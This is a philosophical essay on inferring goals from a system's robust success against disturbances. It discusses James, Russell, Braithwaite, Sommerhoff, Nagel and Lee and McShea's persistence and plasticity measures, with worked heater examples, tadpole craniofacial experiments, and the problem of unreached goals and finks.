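# Inferring an Agent's Goals from Its Ability to Reach a Target Despite Disturbances

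## The inference from reaching a target to having a goal

A system is goal-directed when its behaviour is directed at some outcome, whether or not that outcome occurs. People attribute goals to one another, and biologists and engineers attribute them to falcons, kidneys and homing missiles. They often do so because the system repeatedly reaches a certain outcome from different starting points and despite interference. Philosophers disagree about how much this evidence proves. Some hold that having a goal is nothing more than this kind of robust success. Others take the success as a sign of something further, such as a desire or an inner representation of the outcome. A few doubt that goals belong to the system rather than to the observer's way of seeing it.

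William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890, reprinted 1918), drew the contrast on which the inference rests. Iron filings fly straight to a magnet, but if a card covers the poles, they press against it forever instead of going round the edge. Romeo also moves straight towards Juliet when nothing is in his way, but if someone builds a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another way. His destination is fixed and his path can vary indefinitely, whereas the filings follow a fixed path that reaches the magnet only if nothing happens to block it. James also compared air bubbles with a frog. Bubbles rising through water lodge under an inverted jar, although a small detour would free them, while a frog in the same place explores until it finds its way down and round the rim.

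In these examples, only the response to the obstacle distinguishes Romeo from the filings. Before the wall goes up, the two behave alike, so reaching a target unobstructed is no evidence for or against having a goal.

James concluded from this contrast that the pursuit of future ends, with a choice of means, is the "mark and criterion of the presence of mentality". He knew that a useful result alone proves little, since digestion and plant growth are useful and most people put them down to automatic mechanism. Physiologists, he reported, looked for the same result after they had altered the animal's machinery. In their standard example, they put acid on a headless frog's right knee, and the frog wiped it off with its right foot. When they amputated that foot, the frog often used the left one. Pflüger and Lewes, two nineteenth-century writers on the nervous system, argued that a mere mechanism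 would only have moved the stump, so the frog's spinal cord must act for a purpose. James declined to say whether they were right. In his next chapter, he described the same wiping movements, including the change of foot, as so regular that they almost resemble those of a toy jumping-jack.

The Scottish marine biologist E. S. Russell, in *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* (a chapter of 1945, reissued in 2018), drew up a longer list of marks:

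1. Action stops when the goal is reached.
2. If the goal is not reached, action usually persists.
3. The action may vary: another method replaces one that fails, or one method does more when another does less.
4. The same goal may be reached in different ways and from different beginnings, and the end-state is more constant than the route.
5. Conditions limit the activity but do not determine it.

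His examples show what each mark adds. A rabbit that has lost blood makes new red cells until their number returns to normal. If an experimenter quickly transfuses the missing amount, the extra production never begins, so the activity ends when the end-state is reached, regardless of how much work has been done. A newt that loses the lens of its eye grows another from the upper edge of the iris, which does not help form the lens in the embryo. A starving flatworm cut in two rebuilds itself as two tiny whole worms from its own depleted tissue.

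Russell thought the marks are usually present, but not always. Sparrows that lost their nest in his roof gutter several times rebuilt it in the same place, so they persisted without varying what they did. He also saw that purely physical systems can show some of the marks. A stone rolling downhill comes to a stop too, and an unstable system can reach the same equilibrium from different starting points. He gave most weight to active persistence, alternative means and success in the face of difficulties. His conclusion was much weaker than James's, since he held that the striving he found in wounds and worms is mostly unconscious and blind.

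### The terms

Russell and James both described the evidence in terms that already assume a goal. The word "goal" appears in almost every line of Russell's list, and James's criterion mentions ends and means. To determine whether the evidence supports a goal, the evidence has to be described without assuming one.

A *target* is the outcome that a system tends to reach, such as a room at 20 °C for a thermostat or caught prey for a falcon. Calling it a target does not assume that anything aims at it. A *goal* is an outcome that behaviour is directed at, whether or not the system reaches it. A falcon searching an empty field may have the goal of catching prey even though it catches nothing. A *goal attribution* is the claim that an outcome is a goal of a particular system or of its behaviour.

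A *perturbation* is a change, inside or outside the system, that would keep the system from its target if it did not compensate. Examples are an open window in January for the thermostat and a swerve by the prey for the falcon. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby 2024), which uses the falcon as its running example, defines a disturbance in the same way. Whether a change is a perturbation depends on the target, so a gust that carries the falcon towards its prey is not one. In the literature, *plasticity* means reaching one target by different routes or from different starting points, and *persistence* means compensating for perturbations.

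A *capacity* is something a system can do under some conditions. The falcon has the capacity to land on a fence post, even if it shows no tendency to do so. A *disposition* is a property defined by what the system or object that has it would do under given conditions. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and a perched falcon can be disposed to chase pigeons even when none are around.

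Finally, a *function* is what a part or trait is for. The thermostat's bimetallic strip has the function of gauging temperature, and the falcon's talons have the function of gripping, but neither has a goal. Tugby, in *Teleology*, gives the example of coat pegs, which serve a function whenever somebody hangs up a coat but are too simple to pursue anything. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, argues that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is.

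### The argument in four steps

In these terms the inference runs as follows.

1. The system has reached target G in a range of tested conditions and has made up for perturbations.
2. So it has a standing disposition to reach G, which also covers conditions that nobody has tested.
3. A system with such a disposition has a goal, either because the disposition is what having a goal consists in or because a goal best explains it.
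4. That goal is G, and not something that merely accompanies G.

Step 1 combines an observation with a claim about what would have happened otherwise. To count the open window as a perturbation, one has to know that the room would have cooled if the heating had not come on. An experimenter can test this by switching off the heating, but a similar comparison is harder to make for a falcon in the wild.

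Step 2 is an induction, so it can generalize too far from the cases observed. One of Russell's own cases shows how. A dung beetle that has lost both hind legs still rolls its ball, using its middle legs and the stumps. If it loses the middle legs as well, it pushes with the stumps and the end of its abdomen, and it even manages to bury the ball. But a beetle that loses only its fore legs is helpless. The beetle does have a disposition to move its ball, but an observer who had seen only the first two operations might wrongly conclude that it can make up for the loss of any legs. A careful version of step 2 therefore specifies the range of conditions it covers.

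Step 3 can be read as two different arguments. On the first reading, having a goal simply means having the disposition, so no evidence beyond the disposition is needed, but a single system with the disposition and no goal would refute the theory. On the second, a goal is the best explanation of the disposition. One odd case would not refute that claim, and the dispute is over what else could produce the same pattern. Pflüger and Lewes made the second argument. Their opponents had a rival explanation, that the spinal cord is wired to bring up whichever foot can reach the acid.

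Step 4 is easy to overlook because the target usually has an obvious name. But a thermostat that holds a room at 20 °C also holds its metal strip at a nearly constant curvature, and a falcon that catches pigeons also thins out the flock. As long as two outcomes occur together, a system that overcomes a perturbation in reaching one also overcomes it in reaching the other, so more trials of the same kind will not show which is the goal. Okasha thinks this problem is severe, and writes that a process's actual behaviour leaves its goal heavily underdetermined. Someone who accepts the first three steps can be confident that a system has some goal while having little idea which one it is.

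### What makes an attribution true, and how we can tell

Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, observes that people readily distinguish a woodpecker hunting for grubs from a pendulum returning to rest, and then asks what makes a system goal-directed. Being good at sorting the cases does not answer that question. The facts about a system that make a goal attribution true may be quite different from the evidence that lets an observer tell it is true.

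According to Okasha, the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel conflated the two. In lectures in 1977, Nagel defended the *system-property theory*, on which being goal-directed is just being organised in a way that produces plastic and persistent behaviour. The biologist Ernst Mayr, one of his opponents, held that a process is goal-directed because an evolved program, chiefly a genetic one, guides it. Nagel's main objection, as Okasha reports it, was that observers reliably judge which processes are goal-directed even though they cannot see the program. Their judgement must therefore rest on something else, and Nagel looked for a definition in terms of behaviour. In his *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited*, Suppes (1980) agreed that we attribute goal-directedness without any chance to examine an internal program.

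Okasha replies that the way we recognise a thing is at best a fallible guide to what the thing is. Even if we can only recognise goal-directedness by watching behaviour, it may still consist in control by an inner program. This seems right, since people could tell water from wine long before anyone knew the chemical composition of either. Nagel's defenders might fall back on the claim that the word "goal" cannot *mean* control by a program, because people who have never heard of genetic programs use the word competently. That is plausible, but it is weaker than what Nagel needed, because water is H₂O even though the word "water" does not mean H₂O.

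The objection removes one argument for the system-property theory but does not refute the theory. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited* (Suppes, 2012) sets out Nagel's other objections to Mayr. The most interesting is that a program in Mayr's sense controls the knee jerk, yet the reflex does not seem goal-directed, so control by a program cannot be enough for goal-directedness. This is an argument about what goal-directedness is, and Okasha's distinction does not affect it. It is a problem for Mayr if the knee jerk is excluded simply because nobody would call it goal-directed. In Suppes's summary, however, the reflex is excluded because it lacks persistence, which assumes the behavioural standard that Mayr rejects.

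One can accept behavioural tests for goals while rejecting a behavioural theory of what goals are, as Tugby does. He argues that patterns of behaviour do not make goal attributions true. But he accepts that if a system placed in varied situations keeps adjusting so as to reach a hypothesised goal, this is prima facie evidence that the system has that goal, which further tests can confirm. On a view like his, step 3 can fail in particular cases, so it matters how often systems without goals show the same robustness. For a system-property theorist, step 3 cannot fail in this way, and the risk lies in steps 2 and 4.

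### A thin and a thick sense of "goal-directed"

Some of the disagreement about step 3 is verbal. As Okasha points out, "goal-directed" has had different meanings in two debates. Mayr and Nagel used it in a *thin* sense, in which a tadpole's development into a frog and the regulation of body temperature are both goal-directed. Nagel used the tadpole to argue against modelling all goals on human wanting, since nothing in its genetic material is usefully like a desire or a belief. Researchers on animal minds use a *thick* sense, in which behaviour is goal-directed only if it stems from belief-like and desire-like states. An insect's flight towards light is goal-directed in the thin sense, but researchers on animal minds treat it as a standard example of behaviour that is not goal-directed.

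Testing for a goal in the thick sense requires different experiments. Okasha describes two criteria that the psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed in 2001 to separate goal-directed actions from habits. A goal-directed action must be sensitive to whether its outcome is currently a goal for the animal, and to the causal link between action and outcome. To apply the first criterion, an experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for a reward and then devalues the reward by conditioning. If the rat presses anyway, the pressing is a habit. This nearly reverses James's test, because the experimenter leaves the way open and checks whether the agent stops, rather than blocking the way with a wall and checking whether the agent still reaches the outcome. A rat that kept pressing through every obstacle, for a reward it no longer wanted, would do well on James's test but fail the devaluation test.

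Okasha finds the causal criterion too strict, because an animal might act on something like beliefs and desires without being able to learn what causes what. He prefers a vaguer standard: behaviour is goal-directed in the thick sense when it is so flexible and complex that it cannot feasibly be explained without such states. This standard returns to the second reading of step 3, which depends on which rival explanations anyone has thought of.

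The hunting spider *Portia* takes detours to reach its prey, but experiments that Okasha cites found that it does not plan them. The detours take the prey out of its sight, and it appears to scan the ground carefully before it sets off, which looks very much like Romeo planning his way round the wall. In fact, the spider chooses its direction at each moment by a rule of thumb, based on whether there are horizontal lines in its field of vision, and this rule leads it along the most direct route to the prey. Catching the prey may still be the spider's goal in the thin sense, but the detour, the behaviour that impressed James in Romeo, is not evidence that the spider has a plan.

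## Plasticity and persistence as a definition of goal-directedness

The system-property theorists of the mid-twentieth century adopted the first reading of step 3 and tried to specify the disposition that having a goal consists in. Defining it by plasticity and persistence is attractive because the definition doesn't mention wanting, aiming or intending. If this definition is correct, biologists and engineers can keep talking about goals, and everything they say about them can be restated in terms of causes and effects.

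On this theory, whether a system is goal-directed depends on how it works now, regardless of its history. A heat-seeking missile that came together by accident in a scrapyard would be as goal-directed as one from a factory. The designer's intentions do not determine a system's goals either. Tugby uses an example from Rosenblueth and Wiener, two founders of cybernetics, of a weapon whose organisation directs it at innocent people, contrary to what its designer wanted. A theorist who hopes to explain goals in purely causal terms also cannot appeal to intentions, because an intention already has a goal.

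Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) was an early attempt to define goal-directedness. It tied purposeful behaviour to negative feedback, in which a system's output returns as an input that restrains further output, as when a thermostat turns off the heating once a room is warm. But feedback is only one mechanism that could make behaviour plastic and persistent. It also remained unclear how many routes to its goal a system needs, or how large a disturbance it must withstand, to count as goal-directed.

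### The range of conditions in which a system succeeds

The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, in *Scientific Explanation* (1953), made plasticity exact. Suppose a system starts in state *e*. Between then and the end of the process, various things outside the system affect it, and Braithwaite called these the *field conditions*, *f*. Together, *e* and *f* determine what the system does. Some sets of field conditions lead it to the target G and others do not. The *variancy* is the class of those that do:

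φ(*e*) = { *f* : a system that starts in *e* under conditions *f* reaches G }

Behaviour is plastic if the variancy has more than one member. A system that never reaches its target has an empty variancy, so the definition does not easily cover goals that nobody attains.

Suppose, for example, that the target is for a room to reach 20 °C and stay there. The room loses between 0 and 8 units of heat an hour, depending on the weather and the windows, and its temperature is steady when a heater supplies exactly the heat it loses. For simplicity, assume that losses are whole numbers of units and do not depend on the room's temperature. A regulated heater can supply 0 to 5 units an hour. It runs at full power below 20 °C, switches off above 20 °C, and at 20 °C matches the loss up to its 5-unit limit. A second heater always supplies 3 units an hour.

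If the room starts at 20 °C, the regulated heater holds it there for losses of 0 to 5. At a loss of 7, it supplies 5 and the room cools. The fixed heater holds the temperature only when the loss is exactly 3. At 2 the room overheats, and at 4 it cools. The variancies change if the room starts at another temperature:

| Room starts at | Variancy of the regulated heater | Variancy of the fixed heater |
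|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | losses of 0 to 5 | a loss of 3 |
| 16 °C | losses of 0 to 4 | empty |
| 24 °C | losses of 1 to 5 | empty |

The regulated heater cannot warm the room from 16 °C to 20 °C when the loss is 5, because full power only just replaces the lost heat. It also cannot bring the room down from 24 °C to 20 °C when the loss is 0, because nothing cools the room. So a heater that holds the room at 20 °C at a given loss may be unable to bring it there from a different temperature at the same loss.

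The regulated heater is plastic and the fixed one is not, but plasticity comes in degrees. A heater with a maximum of 6 units would do better than one with a maximum of 5. Plasticity is harder to quantify. Starting from 20 °C, the regulated heater can compensate for six of the nine possible losses, or 67%. If losses are measured in half-units, it can compensate for 11 of 17, or 65%, and on a continuous scale, for five-eighths of the range. If losses above 5 occur once in ten years, the heater almost never fails, and none of these percentages is much use to its owner. It is also not always possible to rank two systems. A heater that supplies 2 to 7 units can also compensate for six losses, but it overheats the room on mild days and keeps it warm on some days when the other heater cannot. Which is more plastic depends on how much weight each kind of weather is given.

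The range of conditions also limits what an observer can learn. If the loss is 3 all winter, the two heaters behave identically, so an observer can't tell them apart by measuring the room's temperature.

Braithwaite distinguished two ways to learn a variancy. One can work it out from the mechanism, for example by reading the maximum output on the heater's rating plate, or infer it from the conditions in which the system has succeeded before. Either way, one may predict that the system will reach its target if the conditions likely to arise all belong to the variancy. Braithwaite thought that explanations by goals are useful when the knowledge comes from past success, since someone who already knows the mechanism can predict the outcome without mentioning a goal. Inferring the variancy from past success is the induction in step 2. An observer who has watched the regulated heater succeed at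 losses of 1 to 4 knows four members of its variancy and has to guess the rest.

### Compensating for a change

Persistence concerns how a system responds when conditions change along the way. Suppose the room is at 20 °C with a loss of 3. The regulated heater can make up for an increase in loss of up to 2 units when somebody opens a window, and for a decrease of up to 3 when the window closes again and the sun comes out. The fixed heater cannot make up for either. Persistence is therefore also a matter of degree, and it depends on the system's state when the disturbance arrives. At a loss of 5, the regulated heater is at full output and has no persistence against a further rise.

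A system can have plasticity without persistence. For example, suppose a heater measures the outdoor temperature at dawn, sets its output to match the expected heat loss and keeps that setting until the next morning. It holds the room at 20 °C on any day with a steady heat loss of 0 to 5, but it fails if someone opens a window at noon. In Braithwaite's terms, such a day is another set of field conditions, and it lies outside this heater's variancy. Persistence is then plasticity with respect to conditions that vary over time, so his definition can express both properties.

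Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) went further into what compensation involves. The central notion of the book is *directive correlation*, a fit between a system's response and its surroundings that a common cause produces. Suppose a pigeon veers left. A moment later, the pigeon is in a certain place (the state of the surroundings, E) and the falcon is flying in a certain direction (the response, R). Shortly afterwards, the falcon catches the pigeon (the outcome, G). The falcon's response is directively correlated with its surroundings, with respect to G, if three things are true:

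1. If the earlier event had been different, within some range, both E and R would have been different.
2. Each of the matching pairs of E and R that would have resulted leads to G.
3. Mismatched pairs do not lead to G.

Sommerhoff called the earlier event the *coenetic variable* and the outcome the *focal condition*. The degree of correlation increases with the range in the first clause.

In the heater example, opening the window is the earlier event, the loss of heat is E and the heater's output is R. Nine possible losses and six possible outputs make 54 pairs, of which only six keep the temperature steady. As long as the loss is no more than 5, the regulated heater always ends up with one of these six pairs. The fixed heater fails the first clause because opening the window changes the loss but not the output. This is true even on a day when the loss is 3 and the room stays at 20 °C. Braithwaite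 would say that the fixed heater succeeds in one condition out of nine, but on Sommerhoff's analysis that success involves no directive correlation.

The common cause also rules out luck. On days when the loss is between 0 and 5, someone who turns the regulated heater's dial at random will hit the right setting one time in six, and will do so three days in a row one time in 216. An onlooker who saw only those three days would see the output match the loss each time. But nothing connects the two, and the room would have cooled if the weather had been different. A record of successes is therefore not enough for step 1.

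Directive correlation does not require feedback. The heater that sets itself at dawn receives no information about the room's temperature, but its output matches the day's heat loss because the dawn temperature influences both. Sommerhoff's definition therefore covers systems that anticipate a disturbance as well as those that correct for it. This seems to improve on the 1943 proposal, because a falcon that flies to where the pigeon is about to be is no less goal-directed than one that always flies toward the pigeon's current position.

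### Compensation among the parts

In *The Structure of Science* (1961), Nagel looked inside the system and described it by its *state variables*, quantities that give the condition of each part that matters to the target G. Suppose the variables have values that produce G, and one of them changes. This is a *primary change* if, on its own, it would take the system away from G. The system is "directively organized" with respect to G if primary changes within some range cause changes in other variables that keep the system at G or bring it back.

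Nagel's example in his 1977 lectures, as Okasha reports, was the water content of human blood, which the body keeps at about 90%. The relevant variables could be the rates at which water enters the blood from the gut, is removed by the kidneys, and passes between the blood and other tissues. When someone drinks a litre of water, the primary change is a rise in the first rate, which by itself would dilute the blood. The kidneys then excrete more water, and the content returns to its usual level. After a long run in the heat, the primary change is a loss of water through sweat. The kidneys retain more water, and water moves from the tissues into the blood. The process is plastic because the blood returns to the same state by different routes, and persistent because a change in one flow makes up for a change in another. Like the heater, it has a limit. The kidneys can only slow the loss of water,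 so someone who goes on sweating without drinking will eventually become dehydrated.

The idea of a primary change lets Nagel's definition distinguish robust success from insensitivity to the surroundings, which can look like it. A boulder stays where it is in sun, rain and wind, so if the target is staying put, its variancy is enormous, and the definition of variancy alone would let us call the boulder plastic. But the wind would not move the boulder even if no part of it responded, so the wind is not a primary change and the boulder is not compensating for anything. Nagel added a further condition, which he called orthogonality, to exclude a marble that comes to rest at the bottom of a bowl.

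Nagel's definition is also harder to apply. Estimating a variancy requires a record of the conditions and results, but showing that a system is directively organised requires finding out which parts changed and whether one change caused the other. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, therefore class Nagel's account as mechanistic and those of Braithwaite and Sommerhoff as behavioural. "Mechanistic" is a fair label as long as it does not suggest a particular mechanism, since the variables can be flows of water in a kidney or the angle of a torpedo's rudder, provided that they are related in the right way.

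### Measuring the two properties

These definitions allow for degrees, but none produces a number for comparing cases. Lee and McShea proposed separate measures for plasticity and persistence. They thought it premature to look for a threshold above which a system counts as goal-directed, and their measures are for systems that people already agree to call goal-directed.

They define persistence as the tendency to move towards the target more often than chance would produce. If *n* is the total number of moves and *g* is the number of moves that bring the system closer, persistence is

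P = (*g*/*n* − R) / (1 − R)

where R is the probability that something moving at random would get closer. On an open line, half of all random moves are good ones, so R is 0.5. A system that makes 75% good moves then has a persistence of 0.5, one that moves at random has 0, and one that never makes a bad move has 1. Walls and edges change R. A bacterium near the edge of a dish will often swim towards the middle simply because it cannot swim the other way, and the formula is meant to subtract such moves.

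Plasticity compares the length of the path with the distance at the start. Lee and McShea plot one against the other for many journeys, fit a straight line and take the inverse of its slope S:

Q = 1/S

For something that always heads straight to the target, each extra unit of distance adds one unit to the path, so Q is 1. If each extra unit adds two, Q is 0.5. Sommerhoff and Nagel used plasticity differently, to mean whether a system reaches the target from various starting points. Lee and McShea reply that in one or two dimensions, even a random walker will eventually reach any given point if nothing stops it. They are right, and the same problem affects Braithwaite's variancy. Without a deadline, a random walker on an endless street has a very large variancy with respect to any point on it.

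Neither formula includes a term for disturbances. Persistence is calculated from wherever the system is, assuming that how it got there makes no difference. This assumption is reasonable for a bacterium in a slight current, but less so when the disturbance damages the system, as when the physiologists in James's example cut off the frog's foot.

Lee and McShea tried the measures on one human being and on *E. coli* bacteria, which swim in straight runs and tumble into a new random direction after each one. The runs last longer when the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising. Other researchers had filmed the bacteria in a narrow channel where the concentration rose steadily towards one end. Lee and McShea noted every half-second whether each bacterium had moved up or down the gradient. In most of the channel, the bias towards moving up was tiny. In one typical stretch, 13,748 of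 26,303 moves were up the gradient, which gives a persistence of 0.045. To measure plasticity, they drew an arbitrary finishing line across the channel and obtained 0.714. A second line, further up the gradient, gave 0.502.

The human subject had to find a heat source hidden under a metal plate by moving one finger along a grid. Over 40 runs, persistence was 0.48 for moves that started three to four grid units from the source, and 0.09 for moves that started eight to nine units away. This is expected, because the subject could feel the heat only from about four units away on average. Plasticity was 0.176, since each extra unit of distance added almost six steps to the search.

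From these results, Lee and McShea conclude that goal-directedness has at least two partly independent components. The bacteria had low persistence and high plasticity, and the human had the reverse. But they also warn that the two set-ups were too different for a comparison between the species to mean much. If so, it is hard to see how the results can support the independence claim.

A further problem is that the two measures are equal in a simple case. Suppose a system moves along an open line in steps of equal length, and each step brings it closer to the target with probability *p*. On average, it gains *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 of a step each time, which is its persistence, P. It therefore needs *d*/P steps on average to cover a distance *d*. The slope is 1/P, so Q = P.

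The human results roughly fit this. Of the subject's 917 moves, 566 were good, which gives a persistence of 0.23 before any correction for edges, compared with a plasticity of 0.18. The bacterial results do not fit. With a persistence of about 0.04, the bacteria should have swum around 25 units for each unit of distance, but the measured slopes were 1.4 and 2.0. This is probably because Lee and McShea calculated plasticity only from bacteria that reached the finishing line while the camera was following them, and those were mostly the ones that happened to swim fairly straight towards it. This selection almost certainly biases the slope, because bacteria with longer paths were less likely to be included. Lee and McShea acknowledge the selection but see no reason why it should have this effect.

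One property can still be high while the other is low if steps differ in length. Lee and McShea imagine one person who zigzags towards a goal in many tiny gains, and another who wanders slowly at random and occasionally makes a long dash straight for it. The first has high persistence and low plasticity, and the second has the reverse. The independence claim may well be true, but this thought experiment supports it much more than the data do.

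The finishing lines show another limit of the measures. Neither line had anything for a bacterium to find, yet each yielded a plasticity score. Lee and McShea say that one must know where the goal is before one can measure anything. Their measures show how robustly a system reaches a target that the observer has chosen, so they can support steps 1 and 2 but cannot show which target is the goal.

### Tadpoles with displaced faces

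Lee and McShea's bacteria swam undisturbed, but an experimenter has to push a system off course to see whether it compensates. Developmental biologists have done this with tadpoles' faces.

Vandenberg, Adams and Levin (2012), in *Normalized Shape and Location of Perturbed Craniofacial Structures in the Xenopus Tadpole*, injected one cell of two-cell African clawed frog embryos with messenger RNA that interfered with a proton pump. The resulting tadpoles had misshapen or misplaced structures on one side of the head. The researchers photographed tadpoles at successive ages and recorded the positions of 32 landmarks on the top and underside of the head to compare shapes numerically. As the tadpoles grew, the abnormalities became less marked. The jaws and the branchial arches, which support the gills, came closest to normal. The eyes and nostrils improved too, but less consistently.

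Most tellingly, the displaced structures moved along paths they do not take in normal development. If each structure carried out a fixed series of movements, one that began in the wrong place would end in the wrong place. Vandenberg and colleagues proposed that the tadpole has some mechanism for measuring the shape and position of its structures. Their results support step 1 better than even the most reliable record of normal development could, because the researchers caused the disturbance themselves and the structures changed route in response.

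Pinet, Deolankar and colleagues (*Adaptive correction of craniofacial defects in pre-metamorphic Xenopus laevis tadpoles*, 2019) disturbed the face in four other ways and scored the cartilage at several stages of development, all before the tadpoles began to turn into frogs. They used 15 to 33 tadpoles per group at each stage.

| Treatment | Stage 45 | Stage 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Thioridazine (a drug) | over 60% severely malformed | 13% severely malformed |
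| Ethanol | 24% severely malformed | 12% severely malformed |
| A molecule that blocks cartilage formation | about 80% malformed to some degree | 43% malformed to some degree |
| ICI 118,551 (a drug) | 90–98% severely malformed | 90–98% severely malformed |

Among untreated tadpoles, no more than 10% had malformed cartilage at any stage.

We can call the thioridazine defects perturbations only if we know that they would have lasted had the tadpoles not compensated. The tadpoles given ICI 118,551 did not recover, which shows that a malformed face does not automatically correct itself as the animal grows. Pinet and colleagues suggest that tadpoles can reshape misshapen cartilage but cannot make missing cartilage.

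A system's ability to correct a disturbance can depend on more than the disturbance's size. Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin (2025), in *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, compared thioridazine with ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug. At stage 45, the two drugs had distorted the angle of one cartilage, the ceratohyal, to a similar degree. By stage 49, the angle was normal in the thioridazine group but had become worse in the ivermectin group. A heater that can cope with a given heat loss can also cope with a smaller one, but a tadpole may correct one defect and fail to correct another of the same size. Its success against several kinds of disturbance is therefore weak evidence about how it will respond to a new kind.

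It is also uncertain how much of the improvement is compensation. Researchers have to kill a tadpole to stain its cartilage, so the percentages for stages 45 and 49 come from different animals. If the most deformed tadpoles died early, the figures would improve even if no face had changed. Pinet and colleagues partly answer this by following the eyes of individual tadpoles. Most of those with misshapen eyes after thioridazine matched the controls by stage 50. Ordinary growth might also account for some of the convergence, because the cartilage of untreated tadpoles becomes more uniform before metamorphosis too. But both groups found that two genes involved in breaking down and remodelling tissue were more active in tadpoles that were correcting their defects, although Jones and colleagues found only a slight increase.

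Whether an animal has reached the target also depends on the criterion used. Jones and colleagues treated a defect as corrected once the treated group no longer differed significantly from the controls. But significance depends on the variation within groups as well as the difference between them. In the earlier study, the ethanol group's nostrils never differed from normal by more than 5 degrees. The difference was not significant at stage 45, and it became significant at stage 49 only because the tadpoles within each group had become more alike. By this criterion, the tadpoles had moved away from the target, even though their nostrils had stayed close to it.

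*Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, a later theoretical paper, draws a much stronger conclusion from the 2012 experiment. It presents the tadpole's face as goal-directed activity that meets James's test of "fixed ends with varying means". The evidence for varying means is good, but the evidence for a fixed end is weaker because tadpoles given ivermectin end up with a different face. These tadpoles may have the same goal and fail to reach it, but the landmark data alone do not establish that. The data also do not show that the target is a normal face as a whole, because the landmarks might end up in the same places if each piece of cartilage merely adjusted to its neighbours.

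## Goals that are never reached, and goals as dispositions

The tadpoles that never recovered from ivermectin may have had a normal face as their goal and failed to reach it. If goal-directedness is just plasticity and persistence, it is hard to say what having an unreached goal would mean, because both properties concern outcomes that a system does reach. Yet systems often fail to reach their goals, as when a homing missile follows a decoy or chemists spend years looking for an element that does not exist. If having a goal consists in having a disposition, as on the first reading of step 3, a system must be able to have that disposition without ever reaching the goal.

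### The problem of failure

Tugby discusses an example from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, in which a cat crouches in front of a mousehole. The cat seems to be trying to catch a mouse, but no mouse appears, so there is no chase that could be plastic or persistent. Lowell Nissen, another critic, complained that Braithwaite and others had produced "trial and success" theories. These theories attribute a goal to a kind of system because such systems succeeded in past trials, and they do not account for behaviour that never reaches its goal.

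A system-property theorist might point to the mice this cat has caught at other holes. Those catches make it likely that the cat is after a mouse now, but its present goal cannot consist in them. The cat may have caught birds too, and we cannot tell from its crouching alone which it is waiting for.

Some systems also have no past successes. Pacific salmon return from the sea to spawn in the stream where they hatched, and most make the journey only once. Suppose one fish's home stream has dried up. The fish swims up the river and searches the bank where the stream used to enter. It has never made this journey before and will never complete it, but it seems no less goal-directed than the other salmon in the river.

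The cat and the salmon fail because something is missing from their surroundings, but a system can also fail with its target in plain view. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow described a machine that steers towards a moving light. If it overshoots badly, the light gives it a stronger stimulus to turn back, so it overshoots further on the other side, and its swings grow until it misses the light altogether.

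In a simplified version, the light is still, the machine moves along a line, and each correction moves it *k* times its current distance from the light, towards the light. Each correction therefore multiplies that distance by |1 − *k*|. If *k* is 1.5, a machine that starts 8 metres away overshoots every time, but its distance shrinks to 4, 2 and then 1 metre. If *k* is 2.5, the distance grows to 12, 18 and then 27 metres. This machine starts each correction by moving towards the light but ends it farther away. If we counted only the moves that end closer to the target, it would do no better than a machine that always moved away from the light.

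Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. When such a patient tries to carry a glass of water from a table to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as it gets closer, and the water spills. People still recognize that he was trying to drink, even though he failed.

### What the cat would have done

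The natural fix is to define the cat's goal by what it would do if a mouse appeared. Tugby says, roughly, that the cat's crouching is directed at catching a mouse if and only if the cat would catch a mouse that came out of the hole, adjusting its behaviour as necessary. This definition still doesn't mention wanting or aiming. It is also close to the system-property theorists' earlier view, since Sommerhoff's directive correlation depends on what would have happened in other circumstances.

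The repair works less well for the machine that overshoots. We can imagine adding a mouse to the cat's surroundings, but the machine's light is already there. If the machine fails only when the light moves fast, we can say it would reach a slower one. But if *k* is 2.5, it fails from every starting distance, even when the light is still. It would succeed only if somebody changed the machine itself, and with enough changes, any machine would reach the light.

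Even the cat poses a further difficulty. Philosophers have long tried to define dispositions such as fragility by *counterfactuals*, statements about what would happen if something else happened. Each definition met counterexamples, and Tugby shows that critics of the system-property theory had often raised the same kinds of case earlier.

In 1994, C. B. Martin gave a counterexample to the plausible claim that a wire is live if and only if current would flow from it into a conductor that touched it. He imagined a device, the electro-fink, that cuts the power to a live wire the instant a conductor touches it. The wire is live until that instant, but no current would flow into the conductor. Martin's example gave rise to the term *fink* for anything that removes a disposition just when it would otherwise show itself.

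Tugby also gives an example of a fink involving the cat. Suppose that if a mouse appeared, the cat's owner would immediately offer the cat salmon, which it much prefers. The cat would lose interest in the mouse, so it is false that the cat would catch a mouse if one appeared, but catching one was still its goal as it crouched there. Nissen had described a similar case in 1981, in which a person really has the goal of unlocking a door but would give up if the lock looked intimidating.

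Finks can also work in reverse. If a device turned the power on when a conductor touched a dead wire, the counterfactual would be true of that wire even though it was not live. A cat dozing beside the hole is a similar case. A mouse would wake it and it would catch the mouse, but it is not trying to catch anything while it sleeps. This matters for step 2, because someone who releases mice to find out what goal the cat has may give it that goal by running the test. The cat would pass every time, but the observer would still be wrong about what it was doing beforehand.

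In 1997, the philosopher David Lewis replied that finks work by changing the thing that has the disposition. His amended analysis requires an *intrinsic* property B, which is a property that the thing has in itself, whatever its surroundings. Something is disposed at time *t* to give a response to a stimulus if and only if:

1. it has some intrinsic property B at *t*; and
2. for some later time *t′*, if it received the stimulus at *t* and kept B until *t′*, the stimulus and its having B would together cause the response, with no contribution from its other intrinsic properties.

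For the live wire, B is its electrical state. We consider only cases in which the wire keeps that state, which excludes the electro-fink. The last part of the second clause deals with the dead wire. It would still be copper when a conductor touched it, but being copper and touching a conductor would not be enough to make a current flow.

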